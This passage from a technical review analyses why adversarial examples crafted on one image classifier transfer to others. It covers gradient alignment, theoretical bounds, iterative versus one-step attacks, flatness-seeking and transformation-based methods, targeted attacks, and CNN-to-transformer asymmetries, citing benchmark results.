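The L2 transfer attack achieves 43% of the white-box gain, matching the formula, but the sign step used in FGSM lowers the victim's loss. The substitute hardly depends on the second pixel, yet the sign step still changes that pixel by the full budget, in the wrong direction for the victim. An FGSM step can therefore lower the victim's loss even when the two gradients are positively aligned.

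For sign steps, the relevant measure of agreement is p, the share of the victim's total absolute slope that lies at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. The transferred step achieves 2p − 1 times the white-box gain. In the example, p is 3/7, so the factor is −1/7. Most published measurements use the cosine even when the attacks have a maximum-norm budget, so they are only an approximate guide to what a sign-based attack can achieve.

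### Three measures and their first tests

Demontis and colleagues propose three measures of how well an attack will transfer:

- The size of the victim's gradient, S, is the ‖g‖ in the formula (or its counterpart for other norms). It limits what any attack on that victim can gain.
- Gradient alignment, R, is the cosine.
- The variability of the substitute's loss, V, is the variance of that loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the substitute on fresh samples of the same kind of data.

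V is not derived from the formula but justified by a separate argument. An attacker maximizes the substitute's loss, and if the maxima move whenever the training sample changes, a victim trained on other data is unlikely to share them. R can rank any set of substitutes against a given victim, but S and V can only be used to compare models trained with the same algorithm.

Their first test used the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST. They trained victims on 5,900 images and substitutes on 5,900 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained each with weak and with strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were used only as victims.

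For every algorithm, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool with a white-box attack. Gradient size, S, was not a reliable way to compare vulnerability across algorithms, because the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Strongly regularised substitutes also had less variable losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average, even when the attacker trained on only a fifth of the data.

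To test whether alignment predicts transfer, the group divided the victim's error rate under the transfer attack by its error rate under the white-box attack. Both attacks had an L2 budget of 1, which amounts to a change of about 9/255 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The ratio rose with alignment, and a permutation test showed that this was unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports the formula's prediction that transfer improves with alignment, but it does not show that the ratio equals the cosine, and the formula concerns losses rather than error rates.

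The random forests have no gradient, so their alignment with a substitute is undefined. Small perturbations from most of the other models still fooled them. In one tree, a node separated 8 from 9 by testing whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

A second test used Drebin, a collection of about 125,000 Android applications, of which about 5,000 are malicious. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious program to make a detector classify it as legitimate. The main results held, except that the random forests were much more robust than in the first test, because an attack that changes few features rarely affects every tree. None of these evasion experiments included a CNN, so the results may not hold for image networks.

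### A lower bound on transfer

Adversarial examples can transfer between two networks even when their gradients are at right angles. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that the decision boundaries of two classifiers can lie arbitrarily close together while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, provided the gradients change direction quickly. Low alignment limits transfer only if both models are also smooth, meaning that their loss gradients change little as the input moves.

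Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer, first in terms of the fastest change of the gradient anywhere in the input space. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, restated it with the curvature of the loss at actual images. An example transfers, in their definition, if both models label the original correctly and both mislabel the altered image. In the notation used here, with s for the substitute and v for the victim, their bound is

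P(transfer) ≥ 1 − α − γₛ − γᵥ − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(cₛ − ε√(2 − 2a))] / (ε − cᵥ)

The attack fails on the substitute with probability at most α. The error rates of the substitute and victim on clean images are γₛ and γᵥ, and a is the lowest alignment on any image. A perturbation that fools the substitute must move the image at least cₛ along the substitute's gradient, while moving any image cᵥ along the victim's gradient is enough to fool the victim. Curvature lowers cₛ and raises cᵥ, so a less smooth model weakens the bound.

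With a perfect attack and two models that make no clean errors, the bound shrinks to

P(transfer) ≥ (cₛ − cᵥ − ε√(2 − 2a)) / (ε − cᵥ)

Suppose that ε is 1, cₛ is 0.8 and cᵥ is 0.3. If the lowest alignment is 0.95, the bound guarantees that at least 26% of the examples transfer. The bound falls to zero at an alignment of 0.875 and to −71% at 0.5. Since a probability cannot be negative, the bound gives no information at alignments of 0.875 or below.

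Even the 26% understates what the proof establishes. At an alignment of 0.95, the perturbation moves at least 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 along the victim's gradient. Only 0.3 is needed to fool the victim, so every example transfers. The bound is best read as a threshold on alignment above which transfer is certain in this idealised case. The theorem doesn't determine whether examples transfer below it.

Real networks are far below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141, or an angle of about 82 degrees, between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, both given standard training on CIFAR-10. Since cₛ cannot exceed ε, the bound needs an alignment above 0.5 on every image unless cᵥ is negative. At 0.141, cᵥ would have to be below −0.31ε. The victim would then have to assign some wrong label on every altered image more confidence than it gave the true label on the original, which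 nearly assumes what the bound is meant to prove.

Zhang and colleagues argue that alignment and smoothness both favour transfer, because raising either one raises the bound. For these networks, however, the bound stays negative even when it rises, so support for the claim has to come from experiments.

### Alignment and success in convolutional networks

An alignment of 0.141 is small but well above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.018 in size. By the first-order formula, a transfer attack at this alignment needs about seven times the white-box budget for the same gain. A perturbation of 16/255 computed on the substitute therefore has roughly the same effect on the victim as a white-box perturbation of 2.3/255, which can be enough to fool it. PGD examples from the ordinary ResNet-18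 fooled the VGG-16 on 42.3% of images at 4/255, 71.4% at 8/255 and 90.6% at 16/255.

Zhang and colleagues trained many versions of the same substitute by different methods, which changed its smoothness and its alignment with the victims. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked four other CNNs on each dataset. For every victim and budget, they correlated the substitutes' success with their alignment and smoothness. The table gives the averages over the four victims. The last column, R², is the share of the variation in success that a linear fit on both factors explains.

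| Images | Budget | Correlation with alignment | Correlation with smoothness | Both factors (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| ImageNette | 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Gradient alignment predicts transfer success well, and best at small perturbation budgets. Smoothness matters more at larger budgets, which Zhang and colleagues explain by the distance from the original image. Alignment describes the gradients at that image, and a larger perturbation moves further away from it, where the two gradients may no longer agree unless they change slowly.

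The decline in the correlation with alignment on CIFAR-10 may be partly a ceiling effect. At 16/255, many substitutes fool the victims more than 90% of the time, which leaves little variation for alignment to predict. On ImageNette, where success rates at 16/255 vary more, the correlation with alignment hardly falls. But a ceiling effect would not explain why the correlation with smoothness rises on both datasets.

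The high correlations also depend on which substitutes were tested. Several training methods reduced alignment drastically, and a factor that varies a lot tends to correlate strongly. Among substitutes trained in the ordinary way, alignment might predict transfer much less well.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, varied the substitute by saving it repeatedly during training. They used five CNN architectures on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.05, about 13/255. For every pair of architectures, higher gradient alignment went with more successful transfer. But in many cases transfer peaked partway through training and then got worse, while alignment stayed about the same. A regression on alignment, its square, the curvature of the substitute's loss and a constant for each architecture explained 68% of the variation in the victims'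 accuracy. That figure includes whatever the constants explain, so it cannot all be attributed to alignment and curvature.

Alignment is much less useful for predicting which victim is easiest to fool. Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary ResNet-18 as the substitute and trained VGG-16 victims with four kinds of data augmentation, which alter the training images or labels:

| Training of the VGG-16 victim | Alignment with the substitute | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
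|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout (hides part of the image) | 0.135 | 76.3% | 38.8% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 0.056 | 79.5% | 42.4% |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 0.038 | 69.3% | 37.5% |
| Label smoothing (softens the labels) | 0.014 | 72.3% | 34.6% |

Alignment falls by a factor of almost ten from the first row to the last, but untargeted success falls by only four points. Differences in the victims' gradient lengths and confidence could offset some of the fall in alignment. Alignment at the original image may also be a poor guide to alignment during the attack. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a mix of directions, one towards each wrong label, weighted by the probability the network gives that label. Label smoothing trains a network to spread its remaining probability evenly, so on a clean image its gradient points towards all nine wrong labels at once. The gradient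 of a network trained without label smoothing may point mainly towards one of them. Once a perturbation has moved the image towards a particular wrong label, the two gradients could agree much better than at the original image.

Alignment is also symmetric, since the angle between two gradients is the same whichever network is the substitute, but transfer success depends on the direction. In an ImageNet experiment with MI-FGSM, Miller and Vosoughi found that examples from a DenseNet-121 left a MobileNet-v2 with 21.3% accuracy, while examples from the MobileNet-v2 left the DenseNet-121 with 29.6%. Alignment cannot explain any of this difference, though clean accuracy may explain some of it.

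Attackers also have trouble measuring alignment, because it requires the victim's gradient. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing substitutes of one architecture with each other, and argue that the results carry over to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality. The inequality gives only a weak guarantee. If one substitute is 82 degrees from the victim and 60 degrees from a second substitute, the second could be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees from the victim. Their direct measurements against VGG-16 are better evidence that the substitutes they recommend align well.

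### ImageNet networks and a budget of 16/255

An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many brightness values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the cosine between two random directions would be about 0.003 in magnitude. Gradients with a cosine far below 0.141 could therefore still reflect something the networks share.

Success rates put a rough upper limit on how far the gradients agree. White-box PGD needs a budget of only 2/255 to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier on nearly every image. If the loss were linear, a transferred sign perturbation of 16/255 could raise it by the same amount with an eighth of the white-box efficiency, which requires matching signs at pixels holding just 56% of the victim's total absolute gradient. Yet in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and the ViT on 7.5%. If these victims are about as sensitive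 as the classifier in the PGD test, either the agreement is below this level on most images or the linear approximation is poor at this distance.

The ViT's lower rate may mean that its gradients agree less with those of a CNN, but in the formula a shorter gradient or greater confidence in the true label would also lower the rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strong data augmentation in standard ViT training reduces alignment with other networks, but they tested this by measuring success rates with ViTs as substitutes, not the angles between gradients.

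There is good evidence that the loss is not linear over a perturbation of 16/255. The error of the first-order formula grows with the square of the budget, while the predicted increase in loss grows in proportion to it, so going from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the predicted increase by 4 and the error by 16. If the loss were linear, I-FGSM would do no better than a single FGSM step. In the benchmark, I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 substitute about twice as often, so for about half of the images the gradient at the original image was not enough to fool even the network it was computed on.

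Momentum would also make no difference if the loss were linear, because the gradient would never change. In Miller and Vosoughi's experiments, the benefit of adding momentum to I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) increased with the curvature of the substitute's loss, with an average correlation of 0.86. The formula also implies that transfer cannot exceed the white-box gain, but Demontis and colleagues point to earlier attacks that did more damage when computed on a substitute than on the victim. They attribute this to smoother substitutes, on which the search is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum.

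In the benchmark, FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 was 18 points higher than I-FGSM's. I-FGSM's extra steps followed the changes in ResNet-50's gradient, which made the attack almost perfect on that network but less successful on VGG-16.

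## How attacks fit the substitute too closely

Researchers usually call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training images and then does badly on new ones. The argument is that extra steps raise the substitute's loss, but the extra rise depends on details of that one model, which the victim lacks. This implies only that the extra steps don't help against the victim. To weaken the attack on the victim, they must also use up perturbation budget that would otherwise have affected it.

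The results for the two simplest attacks in the 2026 benchmark fit this argument. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 substitute on 99.6% of images and FGSM on only 49.2%, but FGSM did better on all twelve victims, including VGG-16 (54.6% against 36.5%) and the ViT (11.9% against 7.5%). FGSM led by less than one percentage point on the two victims whose rates probably consist largely of images they misclassify without any attack. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet networks, found that I-FGSM usually transferred better with fewer steps. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still describes the trade-off between white-box strength and transfer as proven.

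Other results in the benchmark do not fit such a trade-off. MI-FGSM also takes ten steps and fooled the substitute on 99.9% of images, yet its success rate on VGG-16 was 57.9%, slightly higher than FGSM's. Wang and colleagues also conclude that gradient-based attacks that converge faster tend to transfer better, the opposite of what such a trade-off would imply.

### One step makes a larger change

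FGSM changes every brightness value by the full budget of 16, except where the gradient is exactly zero or the value reaches the end of the brightness range. I-FGSM changes a value by that much only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If each step of 1.6 independently moves a value up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2, the root-mean-square change after ten steps is about 10.4, and the whole perturbation is about 65% as long as FGSM's. *Looking From the Future* (2024) similarly notes that an average of sign steps keeps its full length only if every step agrees, as happens when the loss is strictly linear.

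FGSM and I-FGSM therefore differ in perturbation size as well as the number of steps. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two by varying the number and size of the steps independently, with the budget fixed at 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the substitute. Earlier papers had mostly set the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size, so that a pixel could only just reach the edge of the budget. With the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer, and I-FGSM eventually overtook FGSM before levelling off. Larger steps also helped when the number of steps was fixed.

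Attacks with longer perturbations succeeded more often on the victims, so I-FGSM probably trailed partly because its perturbations were small. Length cannot be the only factor, because I-FGSM still overtook FGSM, whose perturbation is already about as long as the budget allows. The extra steps improved transfer, which also contradicts the simple overfitting argument.

The same group questioned whether white-box success is a good measure of an attack's strength. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the true label drops to second place, so once the success rate is near 100%, it can't show whether an attack has become stronger. They instead recorded how far the true label fell in the ranking of all 1,000 labels. A larger fall on the substitute went with a larger fall on the victim, so by this measure stronger attacks transfer better. But on the victims the true label fell only to about 15th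 place on average after 20 steps of 1/255, and to about 40th with larger steps. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which pushes hardest towards the wrong labels that already have the highest probabilities, and propose a loss that pushes towards all wrong labels equally.

A cleaner test would compare one-step and many-step perturbations of the same length. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) makes the single step as large as all the small steps combined, which gives similar lengths for some losses. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) matches either length or attack strength. Both use the matched perturbations to compare interactions, meaning how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on the change to another, and not to compare how many victims each perturbation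 fools. Interactions may not matter much in practice. In the benchmark, IR, the attack that penalises them, scored 59.4% on VGG-16 and 14.8% on the ViT, barely more than MI-FGSM's 57.9% and 14.5%.

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to craft attacks on a random forest, with malware data that described each program by 30 numerical features. FGSM beat ten-step PGD at all eight budgets. They attribute this to overfitting, but PGD's perturbations were also 21% shorter on average. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM's success rate was 45.4% and PGD's was 36.2%, but PGD's perturbation was only about as long as FGSM's would be at a budget of 0.078. FGSM's success rate at 0.075 was 38.9%, so roughly matching the lengths cuts its lead from nine points to about three. At the largest budget, 0.20, the same correction makes no difference.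 Perturbation length seems to account for much of FGSM's lead at most budgets, though attacking a random forest on malware features is unlike attacking an image network.

### Details of one model, or of a family

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested the second premise, that attacks depend on the details of a single model. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then gave the adversarial examples to four other ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds. Their measure is

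JS_Δ = JS(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) / ρ

where f̄ is the average output of the four copies and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between clean images with the original label and clean images with the new one. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as a real change of object would. A value near 0 means that it hardly affected them, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one particular set of weights.

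A targeted PGD attack ran for 100 steps, ten times as many as the benchmark's I-FGSM takes. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of its successful examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so even with the extra steps, the attack produced almost no blind-spot examples at the largest budget. Crawford and colleagues suggest that blind spots often need smaller changes, while the features that predict labels shape the loss during training and so dominate its gradient.

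This is strong evidence against the second premise when substitute and victim share an architecture and training data. The evidence is much weaker for other victims, because a perturbation could depend on something that all ResNet-50s have in common but a ViT lacks. For instance, the examples Mahmood and colleagues made on ResNet-56 usually fooled a retrained copy but seldom fooled a ViT. At budgets of 8/255 or more, the attack probably fits the substitute's architecture and training method more than its particular weights.

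### Four remedies

Attacks designed for transfer try to keep I-FGSM's strength while relying less on the substitute's peculiarities. The benchmark results below all have ResNet-50 as the substitute:

| Attack | What it adds | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one full step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
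| VMI-FGSM | averaging over nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA | averaging, with a penalty for sign changes | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| DIM | random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| L2T | learned mix of transformations | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| OPS | transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| RAP | flat region, worst nearby point | 99.9% | 87.8% | 23.8% |
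| PGN | flat region, short gradient | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% |
| MEF | flat region, sampled neighbours | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

GRA's success rate on the ViT is 38.8 points higher than I-FGSM's, while its white-box success rate is only 2.1 points lower. All the attacks have the same per-pixel limit, so none of their perturbations can be much longer than FGSM's. An attack that does far better than FGSM must therefore perturb the image in a better direction. Some attacks also compute several gradients per step, so the table does not compare them at equal computation.

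**Momentum** makes the change to a pixel less likely to reverse direction between steps. If the reversals come from small irregularities in the substitute's loss, reducing them should help the attack on other models. Fewer reversals also make the perturbation longer. MI-FGSM beats FGSM by only 3.3 points on VGG-16 and 2.6 on the ViT, so its large improvement over I-FGSM could come mostly from the longer perturbation.

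**Averaging over nearby points** removes irregularities more directly. VMI-FGSM samples images around the current one and computes

V(x) = average of ∇J(x″) over nearby x″ − ∇J(x)

The attack adds this difference to the gradient. In the benchmark's notation, the two ∇J(x) terms cancel, so the attack follows the average gradient over the neighbourhood. This is also the gradient of the average loss, so the attack effectively increases a smoothed version of the substitute's loss.

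A loss with one input shows what blurring does. Suppose the substitute's loss is x + 0.05 sin(100x), and the victim shares only the straight line x. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.05, but the slope, 1 + 5 cos(100x), varies between −4 and 6. At the many points where the slope is negative, a sign step goes the wrong way for the victim. Averaging the slope over all points within 0.1 on either side shrinks the ripple's contribution from 5 to 0.27. The slope then stays between 0.73 and 1.27, so every step goes the right way. Averaging helps only if the peculiarities of the substitute's loss are narrower than the neighbourhood, so it cannot remove a broad difference between a CNN and a transformer.

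GRA also uses average gradients from the neighbourhood, and makes smaller changes to pixels whose gradient keeps switching sign between steps. It improves on VMI-FGSM by 13.8 points on VGG-16 and 14.4 on the ViT.

**Transforming the image** before each gradient computation extends this idea beyond small changes in brightness. The attack makes several altered copies, for example by resizing or rotating parts of the image, and averages their gradients:

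ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(Tᵢ(x′), y)

Here T₁ to T_N are random transformations, and the attack still computes the gradient with respect to the untransformed image x′. A perturbation that works only at one exact position or scale contributes little to this average.

Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial examples that transfer also tend to withstand image transformations. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, and 95.1% kept the wrong label the attack had chosen. They also made examples designed not to transfer to other copies of the same architecture. After the same transformations, only 3.9% of these kept the chosen label, and 85.7% returned to the true one. These results cover only one architecture, but they suggest why averaging over transformed images would favour perturbations that also fool other models.

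Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, offer another explanation. Using heatmaps of the areas that matter most to each network's output, they found that networks often rely on different parts of the same object. In one photograph of a snake, ResNet-18 relied on the belly while Swin relied on the head and tail. Their attack cuts the image into four blocks, enlarges them by random amounts and rotates two of them, so that a single substitute responds to more of the object. It averages the gradients over 20 copies transformed this way.

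Some observations in the same paper count against this explanation. DIM and several similar methods reportedly barely change the heatmap of image regions the substitute relies on, yet DIM almost doubles MI-FGSM's success on the ViT in the benchmark. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks, often moves the heatmap off the object entirely, and it scores 54.3% on the ViT. Covering more of the object may help, but transformations can evidently improve transfer without doing so.

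OPS has by far the best results of the input-transformation attacks. It combines transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial example, so it also samples points around that example. Its gap on the ViT is 9.2 points, compared with 92.1 for I-FGSM. The gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently contain enough information to fool this ViT on about nine images in ten, and I-FGSM uses little of it. Other attacks in this class also do well. DeCoWA, which warps the image, reaches 59.8% on the ViT, although its white-box success drops to 92.6%.

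**Seeking flat regions** means looking for an image around which the substitute's loss stays high. If the victim's loss surface has roughly the same shape but is slightly displaced, such an image is more likely than one on a narrow peak to have a high loss on the victim too.

RAP first finds the small change that lowers the loss most, then raises the loss at that worst nearby point. PGN penalises the length of the gradient, because a short gradient means the loss changes little nearby. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, approximates the worst nearby points by sampling and reuses gradients to save computation.

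### The dispute over flatness

Flatness-seeking attacks transfer well, but that doesn't show that flatness is the reason. The PGN paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), acknowledges that the link between flatness and transfer lacks a theoretical analysis. The MEF paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), acknowledges the same. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) does derive a link, but only for transfer between models that have the same architecture and different weights.

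In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argued that existing attacks look for the wrong kind of flatness. They distinguish two measures for an adversarial example x′ and a neighbourhood of radius ξ around it:

zeroth-order flatness: Ψ₀ = max [J(x′) − J(x″)] over all x″ in the neighbourhood

first-order flatness: Ψ₁ = ξ · max ‖∇J(x″)‖₂ over the same x″

Low values of either measure indicate a flat region. Ψ₀ is the largest nearby drop in the loss, and Ψ₁ depends on the steepest slope. They argue that RAP, which relies on Ψ₀, can get stuck in a poor region if the radius or the steps are too small. They also argue that a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes can mislead PGN, which relies on Ψ₁. They call this "deceptive flatness" and propose penalising a weighted average of the two measures.

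Their theory shows that, anywhere in the neighbourhood, the substitute's loss is at most this weighted average below J(x′). This follows almost directly from the definitions and concerns only the substitute. To draw any conclusion about the victim, they have to add a generalisation bound from earlier work.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes the difference between substitute and victim in its bound, and flatness helps only when that difference is limited. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) adds that the loss must also be high, because a flat region with a low loss makes a weak attack. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that its method flattened the loss and improved transfer for all five attacks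 it was added to. The correlation is consistent, but the method also made the perturbations less sensitive to small shifts, which alone could have improved transfer.

The benchmark results don't settle whether flatness improves transfer either. GRA has no explicit flatness objective, yet its 46.3% on the ViT is close to PGN's 50.1%. GNP, another attack that penalises the gradient's length, reaches only 16.9%. RAP beats VMI-FGSM by 17 points on VGG-16 but loses to it by 8 on the ViT. These comparisons suggest that, against the ViT, sampling many neighbours matters at least as much as aiming for flatness. But averaging over neighbours also tends to lead away from narrow peaks, so flatness could still partly explain why it works.

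### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer because they must make the other model predict a chosen label, not just a wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes one team's experiments for a 2017 contest, which included ten-step targeted attacks on single substitutes. These attacks lowered the accuracy of other models but almost never produced the chosen label.

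*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 re-examination by Zhao and colleagues, who found that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after a few steps. Even ten steps were far too few. With enough steps, even I-FGSM achieved high targeted transfer when combined with simple transfer methods. Many of those steps come after the substitute already outputs the chosen label, when the simple overfitting argument predicts that more optimisation will be useless or harmful.

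In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) explain the benefit through the margin, which is the difference between the network's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) for the target label and its logits for other labels. A small margin is enough to fool the substitute, but the victim's boundary between the labels is in a different place, and a larger margin makes the image more likely to cross that boundary too.

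The usual cross-entropy loss does little to increase the margin once the substitute gives the target label a high probability. With two labels, that probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and the slope of the loss with respect to m is −1 / (1 + eᵐ), which approaches 0 as m grows. Zhao and colleagues proposed the logit loss, which is the negative of the target's score, so its slope with respect to that score is always −1.

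| Margin m | Target probability | Size of cross-entropy slope | Size of logit-loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 1 |

Weng and colleagues tracked the margin for 50 images during an attack on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly for the first few steps and then stalled. Under the logit loss, it kept growing, and the attack transferred to VGG-16 much better. Dividing all scores by a constant such as 5 or 20 before computing cross-entropy also kept the margin growing, because a margin of 20 then enters the loss as 4 or 1.

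A sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, so small gradients do not fully explain the stall. Momentum may be part of the reason. If the attack adds up gradients without rescaling them, the large early ones can outweigh the tiny later ones for many steps. A saturated loss is also flat in a way that doesn't help transfer, because cross-entropy can be almost flat around an image whose margin is still too small to fool the victim.

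The benchmark gives targeted attacks 300 steps, but their results still vary enormously. SU and L2T both produce the chosen label on the substitute every time:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 41.5% |

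SU attacks the whole image and a random crop together, and tries to make the substitute's internal features similar for the two. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to overfitting to the source network's features. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced SU, reports that adding it to other attacks improved targeted transfer in every case, but only slightly with the logit loss. According to the paper, the logit loss can grow indefinitely while the similarity term cannot, so the similarity term has less and less influence. SU's 0.9% may therefore depend on the loss and the other methods used with it in the benchmark.

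Po+Trip, which replaces cross-entropy with a different distance to the target label, shows much the same pattern as SU. The logit attack has lower white-box success than either but transfers better. That result fits the familiar trade-off, but L2T has both perfect white-box success and the best transfer in the table. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks and chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step, so it fits the perturbation to different versions of the image throughout its 300 steps. The Everywhere attack, designed for targeted attacks, instead feeds the substitute many local regions of the image to cover more of the areas that different networks rely on, and reaches 23.0% on the ViT.

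## Why transformers are harder to fool from a convolutional substitute

Transfer between a CNN and a ViT depends on which one is the substitute. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and found that adversarial examples computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 23.8% of the time, while those computed on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time. Both rates are far below the 86.7% that examples from ResNet-50 reached on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design.

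A plain ViT was also hard to fool in newer experiments. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment*, ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with a budget of 16/255. Examples from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 9.4% of the time, and examples from ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 41.0% of the time. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, used ResNet-50 as their only substitute, with a budget of 8/255, 50 steps and 5,000 correctly classified photographs. Their MI-FGSM examples fooled the CNN DenseNet-121 on 58.62% of images, ViT-Base on 6.82% and MLP-Mixer on 11.58%.

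DenseNet-121 was the easiest to fool of Wu and Luo's seven CNNs, so comparing it with ViT-Base gives the largest contrast in their data. Only 31.56% of the examples fooled ResNet-152, even though it shares the substitute's design. The average success rate was still much higher for the seven CNNs (44.2%) than for the four transformers (6.8%).

### The two directions compared

The asymmetry does not follow the line between CNNs and transformers very closely. The table gives both directions for six pairs of models:

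| Models A and B | A's examples fool B | B's examples fool A | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 | 23.8% | 44.0% | Mahmood and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 9.4% | 41.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-B | 33.0% | 31.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Swin-B and ViT-B | 13.9% | 58.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 and BiT-50x1 | 55.3% | 24.7% | Mahmood and colleagues |
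| ResNet-56 and ViT-B-16 (CIFAR-100) | 22.2% | 9.0% | Mahmood and colleagues |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fool the windowed transformer Swin-B about as often as examples made on Swin-B fool ResNet-50. Swin-B and ViT-B both use attention, yet the success rate between them differs by 44 points depending on which is the substitute. The same difference is 31 points between ResNet-50 and BiT-50x1, which are both convolutional. On CIFAR-100, the ViT is easier to fool than the convolutional network, the reverse of the usual order.

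The victim's sensitivity can produce these differences, but gradient alignment cannot, because it is symmetric. In white-box tests by Shao and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness level) left ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of ResNet-50, with 28.2% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 48.9%. At 0.003, the figures were 3.2% and 14.6%. Interpolating between these results suggests that an attacker with full access needs a budget two to three times as large for the ViT as for the ResNet. The same would apply to a transferred perturbation, which follows the victim's gradient only loosely.

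Sensitivity does not explain the result for Swin-B and ViT-B. Shao's group found Swin-S only slightly easier to attack directly than ViT-B/16, and Swin-S kept 40.0% and 12.4% accuracy at the same two budgets. If the larger Swin-B is similar, ViT-B must also be a better substitute than Swin-B. ViT-B's examples fooled Chen's nine other models 31.9% to 58.1% of the time, compared with 13.9% to 49.3% for Swin-B's.

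### Fine patterns and non-robust features

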